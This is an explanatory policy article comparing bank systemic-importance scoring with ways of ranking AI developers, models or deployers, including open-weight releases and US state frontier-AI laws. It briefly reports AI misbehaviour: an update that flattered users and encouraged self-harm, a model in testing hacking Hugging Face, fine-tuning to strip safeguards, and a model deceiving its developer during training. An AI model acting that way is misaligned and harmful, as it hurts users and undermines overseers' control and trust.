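# Ranking AI developers, models or deployers when risk leaves the firm that built the model

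## How banks are scored and how AI hazards leave the developer

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is a bank whose failure would seriously damage the world's financial system. Each year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores the world's largest banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, then publishes the names of the banks that score high enough, and those banks must hold extra capital. The scheme grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, and the FSB published the first list in 2011.

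Some writers on AI now want something similar for companies that build AI models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the G-SIB framework as a precedent and suggests obligations that grow with an AI company's systemic importance. It warns that a few companies could become "too big to fail" or gain too much influence over how society works. Such obligations are fairly easy to picture for a company that keeps its models on its own computers, but harder to apply to one that publishes a model for anyone to copy, because strangers can then run and alter it.

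### The bank score

The score has five categories, each worth 20% of the total. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* lists the 13 indicators that feed them:

- Size: the bank's total exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity: its claims and its liabilities outside its home country.
- Interconnectedness: what other financial institutions owe it, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued.
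- Substitutability, or how hard it would be for other banks to take over its services: the assets it looks after for clients, the payments it handles, the share and bond issues it underwrites, and its trading volume.
- Complexity: its privately negotiated derivatives, its hardest-to-value assets, and the securities it holds for trading or sale.

To score a bank on one indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in its sample and multiplies by 10,000. The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The sample includes the world's 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list, and some that national supervisors add. The Committee then averages the indicators within each category, except that in substitutability, payments and client assets each count twice as much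 as underwriting or trading volume, and the category score cannot go above 500. The Committee added that cap because banks that dominate those services were scoring higher than it had intended. Finally, it averages the five category scores and rounds to the nearest whole point, and the cutoff for the list is 130.

Suppose a bank has total exposures of about €3,370 billion. The sample total at the end of 2024 was €112,282 billion, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, so the bank has about 3% of the total and scores 300 for size. If it also scores 200 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 250 for interconnectedness, 150 for substitutability and 100 for complexity, its average score is 200, which is well above the cutoff. Getting rid of all its complex business would lower the average only to 180, and the bank would stay on the list.

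The score also determines how much extra capital a bank must hold. This capital is common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first, and the requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The invented bank falls in the lowest of five buckets, so it must hold an extra 1%. The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the year before, with BNP Paribas one bucket higher and Japan's MUFG one lower, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经).

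| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, among them Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Standard Chartered |

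A bank's calculated score mostly determines whether it is listed and in which bucket. Supervisors can add a bank that falls below the cutoff or move one between buckets, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely. When three banks changed buckets in 2025, the FSB (2025) attributed the moves largely to changes in the complexity of their business.

Because the score is a share, it also depends on what every other bank does. Total exposures across the sample were €66,313 billion at the end of 2013. If a bank's exposures had stayed at €1,000 billion from then until the end of 2024, its size score would have fallen from 151 to 89. The calculation excludes activity outside the sample, which matters if lending moves from banks to nonbanks such as private credit funds.

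Two choices in this design matter for AI. The first is that the Committee scores the consolidated group, meaning a parent company and the subsidiaries counted with it as one. A trading arm in London and a retail bank in São Paulo add to the same total if they belong to the same group. The extra capital requirement also applies to the group, although a country that hosts a subsidiary may impose it on that subsidiary too.

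The other choice is to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A cautious bank and a reckless one with the same 13 figures get the same score. Under the rules, supervisors who override the calculated score should also consider only the impact of a failure.

An AI ranking could copy that second choice, but it would need its own definition of failure. A bank fails on a specific date, whereas a model can do a great deal of harm while the company that built it stays solvent. If that company went bankrupt, the downloaded copies of the model would still exist.

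### One model from training to use

A developer here is the organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. The narrower sense is more useful for a ranking because it separates the company that trained the model from everyone who changed it later.

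Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can reuse or adapt the model. After training, the developer has to decide who gets them.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet, which makes it a hosted model. Customers reach it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most come without the training code and data that the term usually implies. Some developers offer intermediate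 arrangements, such as letting customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

Suppose this developer publishes the weights. A small software firm downloads them and fine-tunes the model on contracts and court filings so that it drafts legal documents better. The firm is a downstream developer because it has modified a model that someone else built, and its legal model is a derivative. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop or merging two models into one also produces a derivative, and people can make derivatives of derivatives. The original is called the base model, and the base model and all its derivatives form a model family.

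The software firm has no data centre, so it pays a cloud company to run the legal model. The cloud company is an intermediary, a party between developer and deployer that hosts, repackages or serves models. Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their weights, is another. A law office then subscribes and uses the model to draft its clients' leases. The law office is the deployer, the organisation or person that uses a model in a product, a service or its own work. If the model gets the same clause wrong in thousands of leases, the developer may never hear about it.

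Organisations often fill several of these roles at once. For example, OpenAI runs GPT-5 as a hosted model, and in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

### Five routes out

A hazard is anything about a model that could lead to harm, such as a flaw or a dangerous ability. It can leave the developer by at least five routes, which differ a lot in what the developer can still see and stop.

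Publishing a model's weights is the most obvious way for hazards to leave the developer, which can then no longer reliably withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published, because nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

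After publishing a model's weights, a developer can look up how often people download them from a hosting site, but it generally cannot see what they do with the model. It can still take the files down, or ask the site to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, though determined people can still find copies elsewhere. The developer can also release a corrected version, but users are free to ignore it. It can forbid certain uses in the licence, but such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Anyone running the model can also switch off a filter for harmful requests that the developer supplies with the weights.

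Publishing weights also opens the second route, modification by others, which may create hazards that the original model did not have. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, a change that standard tests often fail to detect.

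The developer will usually learn of a derivative only if its maker publishes it and names the base model. Researchers are working on ways to mark a model's weights and to infer whether one model descends from another. But some modifications defeat the marks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that a thorough map of open-weight models would take large projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among its priorities, so tracing is still more of a research goal than something a regulator could use to compile a ranking.

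Developers have to do most of the work of preventing harmful modification before release. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to help most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Even so, Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make doing so expensive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more when release is irreversible. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor. Fine-tuning through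 a hosted service is much easier to control, since the provider can inspect the training examples and shut down the modified model.

The third route is through customers who deploy a hosted model. The developer keeps most of its control because it can check who its customers are, monitor what they ask and what the model answers, block particular requests and close accounts. It can also fix the model for every user at once or withdraw it. Governments can force a withdrawal too. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The government has since lifted the restriction.

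Even a developer that hosts its model does not see everything users do with it. A user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. The developer of a hosted legal model would see a law office's requests but not which leases the clients signed. If a cloud company serves the model for the developer, that company may hold the records instead.

Distillation is the fourth route. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Someone can send a hosted model many questions and train a student on the answers. The developer can see the questions and close the accounts if it recognises the pattern, but this doesn't prevent training on answers already collected. The student has its own weights and runs on someone else's computers, so the teacher's developer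 can't patch or withdraw it. If the teacher's weights are public, the developer doesn't see the questions either.

The last route is theft of the weights. A thief could run the stolen model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and could also remove the safeguards inside the model. The developer might not notice the theft, and could not recall the copy if it did, so protection depends entirely on security beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

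These routes all involve people obtaining a model or its outputs. A model can also cause harm outside the company before it is released. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was still testing hacked Hugging Face (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026).

### What to rank

A bank's report covers the loans and debts on the group's books, and banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators. A developer could report some comparable figures, such as the number of requests its hosted models handle. But its report need not cover what other people do with a model they have downloaded, and the developer usually could not find that out if a regulator asked.

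This affects every developer's score, because a G-SIB-style score is a share of a total. Suppose there are only two developers, and each has a model that handles a billion requests a day. One hosts its model, while the other has published the weights and hosts nothing. If regulators count only the use that developers can report, the hosting developer scores 10,000 and the other scores zero. If they could count all use, each would score 5,000.

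A ranking of developers might miss the places where AI risk builds up, so perhaps regulators should start from one of four alternatives.

- Developers. Regulators would score the company that trained the model, much as they score a banking group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal along these lines: a law on frontier AI that covers large developers "rather than AI models or uses", though not as the only way to regulate AI.
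- Models. They would score the base model, perhaps together with its whole family, no matter who runs the copies.
- Deployers. They would score the organisations that put models to use. One law office would hardly register, but a company that ran the same model across a national payment system might.
- Activities. They would not rank anyone. Rules would apply to a particular use, such as drafting legal documents or operating a power grid, whichever model does the work and whoever built it.

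## Whether banks keep their risks on their own books

Banks have left a great deal of lending to nonbanks, which are financial firms that lend or invest without being banks. But banks often fund these nonbanks, so part of the risk stays with them in another form. The argument that regulators can rank banks because loans stay on their books, but could not rank AI developers because models leave the companies that built them, therefore rests on too simple a picture of banks.

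*Banking on Nonbanks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026), puts the nonbank share of global financial assets at about 51% in 2024, up from 43% in 2008. The Financial Stability Board puts the 2024 amount at $256.8 trillion. That total includes the assets of pension funds and insurers, and it grows when asset prices rise, so it is only a loose guide to how much lending has left the banks. Syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, are a better guide. Nonbanks made roughly half of the syndicated loans to non-financial companies in 2024, compared with about 30% during the 2008 crisis.

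### One loan, two routes

Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow €100 million. A bank could lend the whole amount and bear any loss itself. Or a private credit fund could make the loan with €30 million from its investors and €70 million borrowed from the bank. The bank's loan to the fund is senior, meaning the fund must repay it before the investors get anything. The bank also gives the fund a €20 million credit line, which is a promise to lend more when the fund asks.

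If the manufacturer repays only €80 million, the investors absorb the loss and the bank gets all its money back. If the manufacturer repays €60 million, the investors lose everything and the bank loses €10 million, compared with €40 million if it had made the loan itself. The credit line reduces this protection. In a crisis the investors may want their money back, and the fund may draw on the line to pay them. The fund then owes the bank €90 million and has only one troubled loan to repay it with.

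| Manufacturer repays | Bank's loss if it lends directly | Bank's loss if it lends through the fund | Bank's loss if the fund has also paid out the credit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | None | None | None |
| €80 million | €20 million | None | €10 million |
| €60 million | €40 million | €10 million | €30 million |

Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman (2026), in *Transformed Intermediation*, argue that arrangements like this explain the rapid growth of nonbanks. In their view, risk changed form rather than simply leaving the banks, with nonbanks taking on more of the risk that borrowers default and banks taking on more of the risk of having to supply cash at short notice. Nonbanks use senior loans and credit lines from banks to buy junior claims (which take losses first), to finance loans until they can sell them, and to manage their cash needs. This avoids some of the tighter regulation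 that followed the 2008 crisis while still using the banks' deposits and access to public safety nets.

The same economists had made the broader argument two years earlier in *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* (Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman, 2024). That paper used US data on which sectors finance which, and found that nonbanks depended especially heavily on banks. It also found that the two sectors' share prices moved together, although that could happen because the same bad news affects both. The 2026 paper has more direct evidence. It shows that shocks to nonbanks spill over to the banks that provide them with credit lines, particularly in times of stress.

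Such links do not always make a crisis worse. Brunetti and Frei (2026), in *Bank Regulation and the Rise of Nonbank Intermediation*, model a network of banks, nonbanks and the companies that borrow from them. In the model, bank funding of nonbanks amplifies losses when a nonbank owes banks more than it could raise by liquidating its assets under stress. Otherwise the links help to share risk. For the fund in the example, the threshold is €70 million, or €90 million once it has drawn on the credit line. They also estimate that changes in bank funding of nonbanks come mostly from how much nonbanks rely on banks, and less from limits on banks' balance sheets, so tighter bank regulation is unlikely to explain every shift.

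The G-SIB score partly reflects this. Under the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), a bank's interconnectedness includes its loans to financial institutions outside its own group and the full amount of its unused credit lines to them. If the bank in the example lends through the fund, it reports €90 million there, whereas a direct loan to the manufacturer would have added nothing. However, its total exposures, which determine its size score, are lower than with a direct loan. If the bank can cancel the credit line at any time, only 10% of the line is added to the €70 million loan, giving €72 million instead of €100 million.

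On these figures, the bank would score slightly higher by lending through the fund than by lending directly. The indicator for claims on financial institutions has only a third of the weight of the size indicator, but the sample's total for such claims is much smaller than its total exposures, so each euro is a larger share of it.

The Basel Committee tells banks to report their immediate counterparty and not to look through to anyone beyond it. The bank's score therefore reflects its claim on the fund, but not the manufacturer or what the fund owes to others. If three banks finance the same fund, each reports its own claim, and none of their scores shows that all three depend on one borrower. If the fund raises the whole €100 million from pension funds, the loan does not enter any bank's score. Regulators might not find the loan elsewhere either, since the FSB reports severe limitations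 in their data on private credit.

### Moves inside a banking group

A banking group can also shift lending to a nonbank that it owns. Albuquerque and colleagues studied 963 banking groups from 27 countries between 2005 and 2023. They compared what a group's banks and its nonbank subsidiaries lent to the same company in the same quarter, so that changes in the company's demand for credit would not distort the result. When national authorities tightened rules on bank lending by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the banks lent 1% less and the nonbank subsidiaries lent 1% more. The nonbank subsidiaries accounted for about 28% of lending, so the group's total lending fell by about 0.43%, less than half the percentage fall at its banks. US groups account for most of the effect.

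Scoring the whole group deals with this fairly well. Shifting a loan from a bank to a nonbank subsidiary does not reduce the group's total exposures, because the score covers both and leaves out what they owe each other. But the score doesn't reflect the subsidiary's lighter supervision. The IMF study also suggests that rules are harder to avoid when they apply to the whole group. When authorities tightened capital requirements instead, the nonbank subsidiaries cut their lending relative to the banks.

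Banking groups can move capital as well as loans. In *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Cetorelli and Kundu (2026) examined US banking groups after stricter capital requirements took effect in 2015. The requirements applied to each group's banks but not separately to its nonbank subsidiaries, which often had equity to spare. The median nonbank subsidiary had 2% of its group's assets but 16% of its equity. Parent companies collected larger dividends from the nonbanks and put more equity into the banks.

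As a result, the banks built up 5 to 8 percentage points more capital above their required minimum than comparable standalone banks. The equity, assets and lending of the group as a whole did not change. To check that the nonbank subsidiaries were the cause, Cetorelli and Kundu used the dates when US states had opened to out-of-state banks, mostly in the 1980s. Groups from states that opened earlier had had longer to build up nonbank subsidiaries, and their banks gained more capital after 2015.

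Meanwhile the nonbank subsidiaries' capital ratios and loan quality fell, and they expanded into consumer lending. Cetorelli and Kundu simulated a 5% loss on the nonbanks' assets, using balance sheets from 2013, before the transfers began. If parent companies chose to rescue their subsidiaries, the average parent would use up 18% of its spare capital, and 4% of parents would use up all of it.

Such a transfer would leave a group's G-SIB score about the same. That is reasonable for a measure of how much damage the group's failure would do, because the group is as large and connected as before. But none of the 13 indicators measures how much capital each subsidiary has, so the score does not reflect that the nonbank side is weaker. The surcharge does not correct this, since a group can meet a group-wide requirement while one of its subsidiaries has very little capital.

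The two studies differ on whether lending became riskier. Albuquerque and colleagues found little evidence that the extra nonbank lending went disproportionately to risky borrowers, but Cetorelli and Kundu found that loan quality got worse. Both may be right, because the first study covers syndicated loans to companies and the second covers all the business of US nonbank subsidiaries, including loans to consumers.

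Even the boundary of a banking group is partly the regulators' choice. Since its assessment of end-2021 data, the Basel Committee has counted insurance subsidiaries in full when measuring a group's size and interconnectedness, but not when measuring its payments or cross-border activity. Anyone ranking AI models together with their derivatives would have to make similar decisions about what to include in each ranked unit.

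### Whether the surcharge made banks less systemic

The surcharge gives a bank a reason to do less of whatever the score measures. In *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, Migueis and Peirce (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, tested whether banks respond this way, using 276 annual observations of 40 large banks between 2013 and 2021. A bank just below the next surcharge bucket has the most to gain from holding back, so they checked whether such banks' indicators grew more slowly over the following year.

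The analysis gives only limited evidence that banks behave differently when they are close to a higher bucket. In one version, banks close to a higher bucket increased their securities held for trading or sale 18.7 percentage points more slowly. In another, their claims on other financial institutions grew 7.7 points more slowly. Neither effect was statistically significant in both versions. Being close to a higher bucket had no significant effect on a bank's overall score or on an estimate of its capital shortfall in a financial crisis.

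This test can only detect banks that react to a nearby threshold. If the surcharge led every listed bank to grow a little more slowly, the test would miss it. Migueis and Peirce also cite earlier studies that did find reactions. In three of them, banks cut back some activities towards the end of the year, when they measure many of the indicators. In another, G-SIBs lent less to companies after the surcharge came in, but the companies borrowed from other banks instead, so their total borrowing did not fall.

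### What a developer keeps

A bank that leaves a loan for a nonbank to make often keeps a claim on that nonbank. The claim has an amount, a named borrower and a contract, so regulators can measure it. The bank also has a reason to watch the nonbank, because it will lose money if the nonbank fails. Brunetti and Frei could study bank funding of nonbanks because large US banks report these exposures to the Federal Reserve in detail.

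A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps no such claim on the people who download the model, and may have no record of who they are. If someone's derivative model causes harm, the developer does not automatically lose money the way the bank does when the fund defaults. It might face a lawsuit or bad publicity, but only if somebody traces the derivative model back to the original.

Publishing a model also differs from passing on a loan because the developer still has the model afterwards. When the fund lends to the manufacturer, the manufacturer still owes €100 million in total, however many firms are involved in the loan. A published model can run on thousands of computers at once, and a regulator has no fixed total to check the copies against.

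Hosted models are much more like bank loans, because the contracts and usage records persist. A regulator could ask how many requests each customer makes, much as it asks banks how much they have lent to other financial firms. The developer can also cut off a customer during a crisis, which is an advantage over a bank that has committed to a credit line and may have to lend the money.

A model developer's usage records identify only its immediate customers, just as a bank's claim on a fund identifies only the fund. If a software firm builds a hosted model into its legal product, the developer sees the firm's requests but may know nothing about the law offices that use the product.

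A bank can also lose its link to a loan, for example if the fund that made the loan repays the bank and borrows from an insurer instead. A loan with no bank money behind it is probably the closest thing in finance to a published model, because the lending continues but no bank reports it. The fund still knows what it has lent and the manufacturer knows whom to repay, so a regulator with the power to question them could find the loan.

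## The case for ranking developers

A published model can end up on computers its developer will never know about, but a company still had to train it, and few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Ranking developers would let regulators concentrate on those few companies.

The comparison with banks goes back at least to 2023. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned that if leading models came to direct production across much of an industry, an error in one of them could halt the industry. They suggested that regulators could require developers of leading models to invest proportionally in safety research, by analogy with banks' capital requirements. The analogy is loose because safety research, unlike capital, doesn't absorb losses after something goes wrong.

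They also expected only a few companies to offer leading models, because models are expensive to train but comparatively cheap to run, and they expected intense competition among the companies behind the leaders. If they were right, a ranking of developers would suit the leading companies much better than the rest.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a more detailed argument for regulating the firm. The paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. It proposes a threshold for coverage, not a ranking, but its reasons for regulating the firm apply to both.

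### Why start with the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms are building frontier systems, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments have few people who understand the technology, and a short list of companies lets those people focus their work. It also spares start-ups the cost of complying.

Frontier companies also change more slowly than their models. A rule based on a model's technical properties can go out of date when developers find a new way to make models more capable, which is one of the pair's objections to such rules. Legislators who know little about AI can still follow how much a company spends.

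US law already treats many financial firms this way. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, start with the product, because a drug takes years to develop and the manufacturer's later actions seldom make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory.

The comparison with banks works well for a hosted model. A published model is more like the pill, except that people outside the firm can make it more dangerous.

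Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that do not belong to any single model, which a score for each model would miss. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithm, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build its own powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures.

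Internal use raises a similar problem. If a developer uses its best model to trade on financial markets without releasing it, the danger depends partly on the model and partly on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software involved. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also started inside a developer.

Two models can be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Someone with access to both could combine them. Failures can also spread from one model to the next, for example if a developer uses a model with harmful goals to build its successors or to monitor the company's security.

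A score modelled on the one for banks would identify which companies have to follow rules on guarding secrets and vetting staff. It would not measure how well a developer does these things, because it would leave out how likely a failure is. The rules could be light, such as regular reports on any dangerous abilities the company has found, or as strict as the supervision of nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict they should be.

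### A $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted sample wording to show how a law could identify these firms. It would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models would count, so a company could spend billions on software that reads medical scans without reaching the threshold. They present the figure as an illustration, and legislators could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine several conditions.

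A company's spending is a reasonable guide to how advanced its work is, but a poor one to how much damage its failure would do. If two developers each spend $2 billion, the trigger treats them alike even if one has 500 million users and the other has none. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a very widely used system could pose risks similar to a large bank's, since one successful attack on it could cause failures across the economy. A ranking based on that argument would need figures on use as well as spending.

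A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year could set up three companies that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this sort of thing before:

- In company law, courts can "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners.
- In bankruptcy, they can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
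- Labour law has a test for whether several companies are really one employer.
- Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control.

Any of these approaches could lead a regulator to combine the three subsidiaries again. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to work even better in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that trying to evade the rules would be obvious.

This is a good answer for companies that a developer controls, and it resembles how the Basel Committee scores a whole banking group. It does not help with a stranger who downloads the developer's model, because the stranger isn't hiding anything for the developer and no test of common control would connect them.

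### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that single out large AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

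The laws share most of their definitions. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a broadly capable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) to train. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started training such a model. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is also a large frontier developer. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

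Large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. The plan has to cover internal use of models, internal governance, and protection of unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. These requirements largely address the firm-level risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan, although they do not mention algorithmic secrets. In Illinois, the duty to publish a plan and the audits both begin in 2028.

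Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers.

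All three laws therefore combine a test of the model with a test of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such combinations could be a sensible intermediate step but would keep some of the drawbacks of testing models.

From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York or Illinois, and each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. These lists are the closest thing in the three laws to the FSB's list of banks, but they have no scores and rely on companies to file. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's list will come from a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, according to the bill text (New York State Senate, 2026).

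### Four invented companies

The table applies the state laws and the $1 billion trigger to four invented companies that all publish their models' weights. The compute column gives the number of operations the company itself used in training.

| Company | Compute | Revenue, with affiliates | AI research spending | State laws | $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Applies |
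| Frugal laboratory | 6 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $200 million | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Foreign conglomerate | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $3 billion | Full duties, on paper | Applies, on paper |
| Software firm that fine-tunes someone else's model | 10²³ | $5 million | $2 million | Probably do not apply | Does not apply |

The start-up has trained a frontier model but earns too little to count as large. It must publish the basic facts and report incidents, but it does not need a plan for catastrophic risks or an audit. That would change if a company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled it. Revenue is an awkward measure for developers that publish weights, because a model that anyone can download for free may spread widely without earning its developer much.

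Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced the state's compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold. The start-up might have counted as large under the old definition.

The frugal laboratory used less than 10²⁶ operations, so none of the laws applies to it, however capable its model is. It would be exempt even if it earned $10 billion a year. California's legislators narrowed their bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to the California State Assembly, the changes excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The laws also don't mention the compute that went into a teacher model, so distillation could produce a capable student model below the threshold.

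For the foreign conglomerate, the main difficulty is enforcement. California's law has no clause limiting it to companies or models in the state. New York's applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. Deploying includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights that New Yorkers can download would probably count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a similar condition only for the disclosure statement.

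A state attorney general would still have to take the conglomerate to court and collect the money. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In the other two states, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in revenue and no assets in the United States might ignore the case.

The software firm fine-tuned a frontier model on legal documents, using only a thousandth of the threshold compute. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, so the firm has no duties there. The Illinois wording is less clear, because it covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include compute from the original training run. Someone could argue that this makes the software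 firm a frontier developer, although its low revenue would exempt it from penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions closely track those of the other two states, so a court might well read them the same way.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuned models, according to the California State Assembly. Even that threshold was 300 times the number of operations the software firm used.

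A model can also cross the threshold when no single company does. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and an unrelated company trains it further with another 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which appears to make the result a frontier model, because the definition counts the original training and later modifications. But neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer in California or New York, so neither would have any duties.

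It is also unclear who should report on a modified model. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the California bill, asks whether the original developer would have to update its report after someone else substantially altered its model. The law as passed requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Probably neither company has to report, because the original developer has not deployed the software firm's version and the software firm is not a frontier developer.

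### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the objection that the frugal laboratory illustrates. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier might help many people make biological weapons, and regulating the largest developers might not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think such regulation would be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. These could include new kinds of risk, such as a model deceiving its developer during training, and worse versions of familiar ones, such as a more capable agent helping to make a weapon.

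California's legislators foresaw the same problem, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. In doing so, the department must consider how easily outsiders can verify which companies qualify.

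Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier. A second set of rules could apply to the firms building dangerous models if there were only a manageable number of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Governments could also restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

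They are more confident about preparing for misuse. They think that if dangerous abilities did spread, society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Much of that defence would probably rely on frontier models, so governments would still need to decide how to regulate the companies that build them.

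## The case for ranking models and their derivatives

Someone who downloads a model gets its dangerous abilities and its flaws. Regulators learn little about that copy from the developer's score, but the model's score still applies, whoever runs the copy and even if the developer has gone out of business. Regulators can also test a published model without the developer's help, because they can download it too.

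A ranking of models would cover some companies that the triggers for large developers miss. The frugal laboratory in the previous section used too little computing power for any of the state laws to apply, but its model could still rank near the top if it was dangerous enough.

Another reason to score models is that many services can depend on the same one. A law office, a bank and a hospital might buy software from three suppliers and assume that the products would not all fail together. If all three suppliers fine-tuned the same base model, one flaw in it could affect every product. Scoring the suppliers separately would not reveal this shared dependence, just as scoring three banks separately does not reveal that they have all lent to the same fund.

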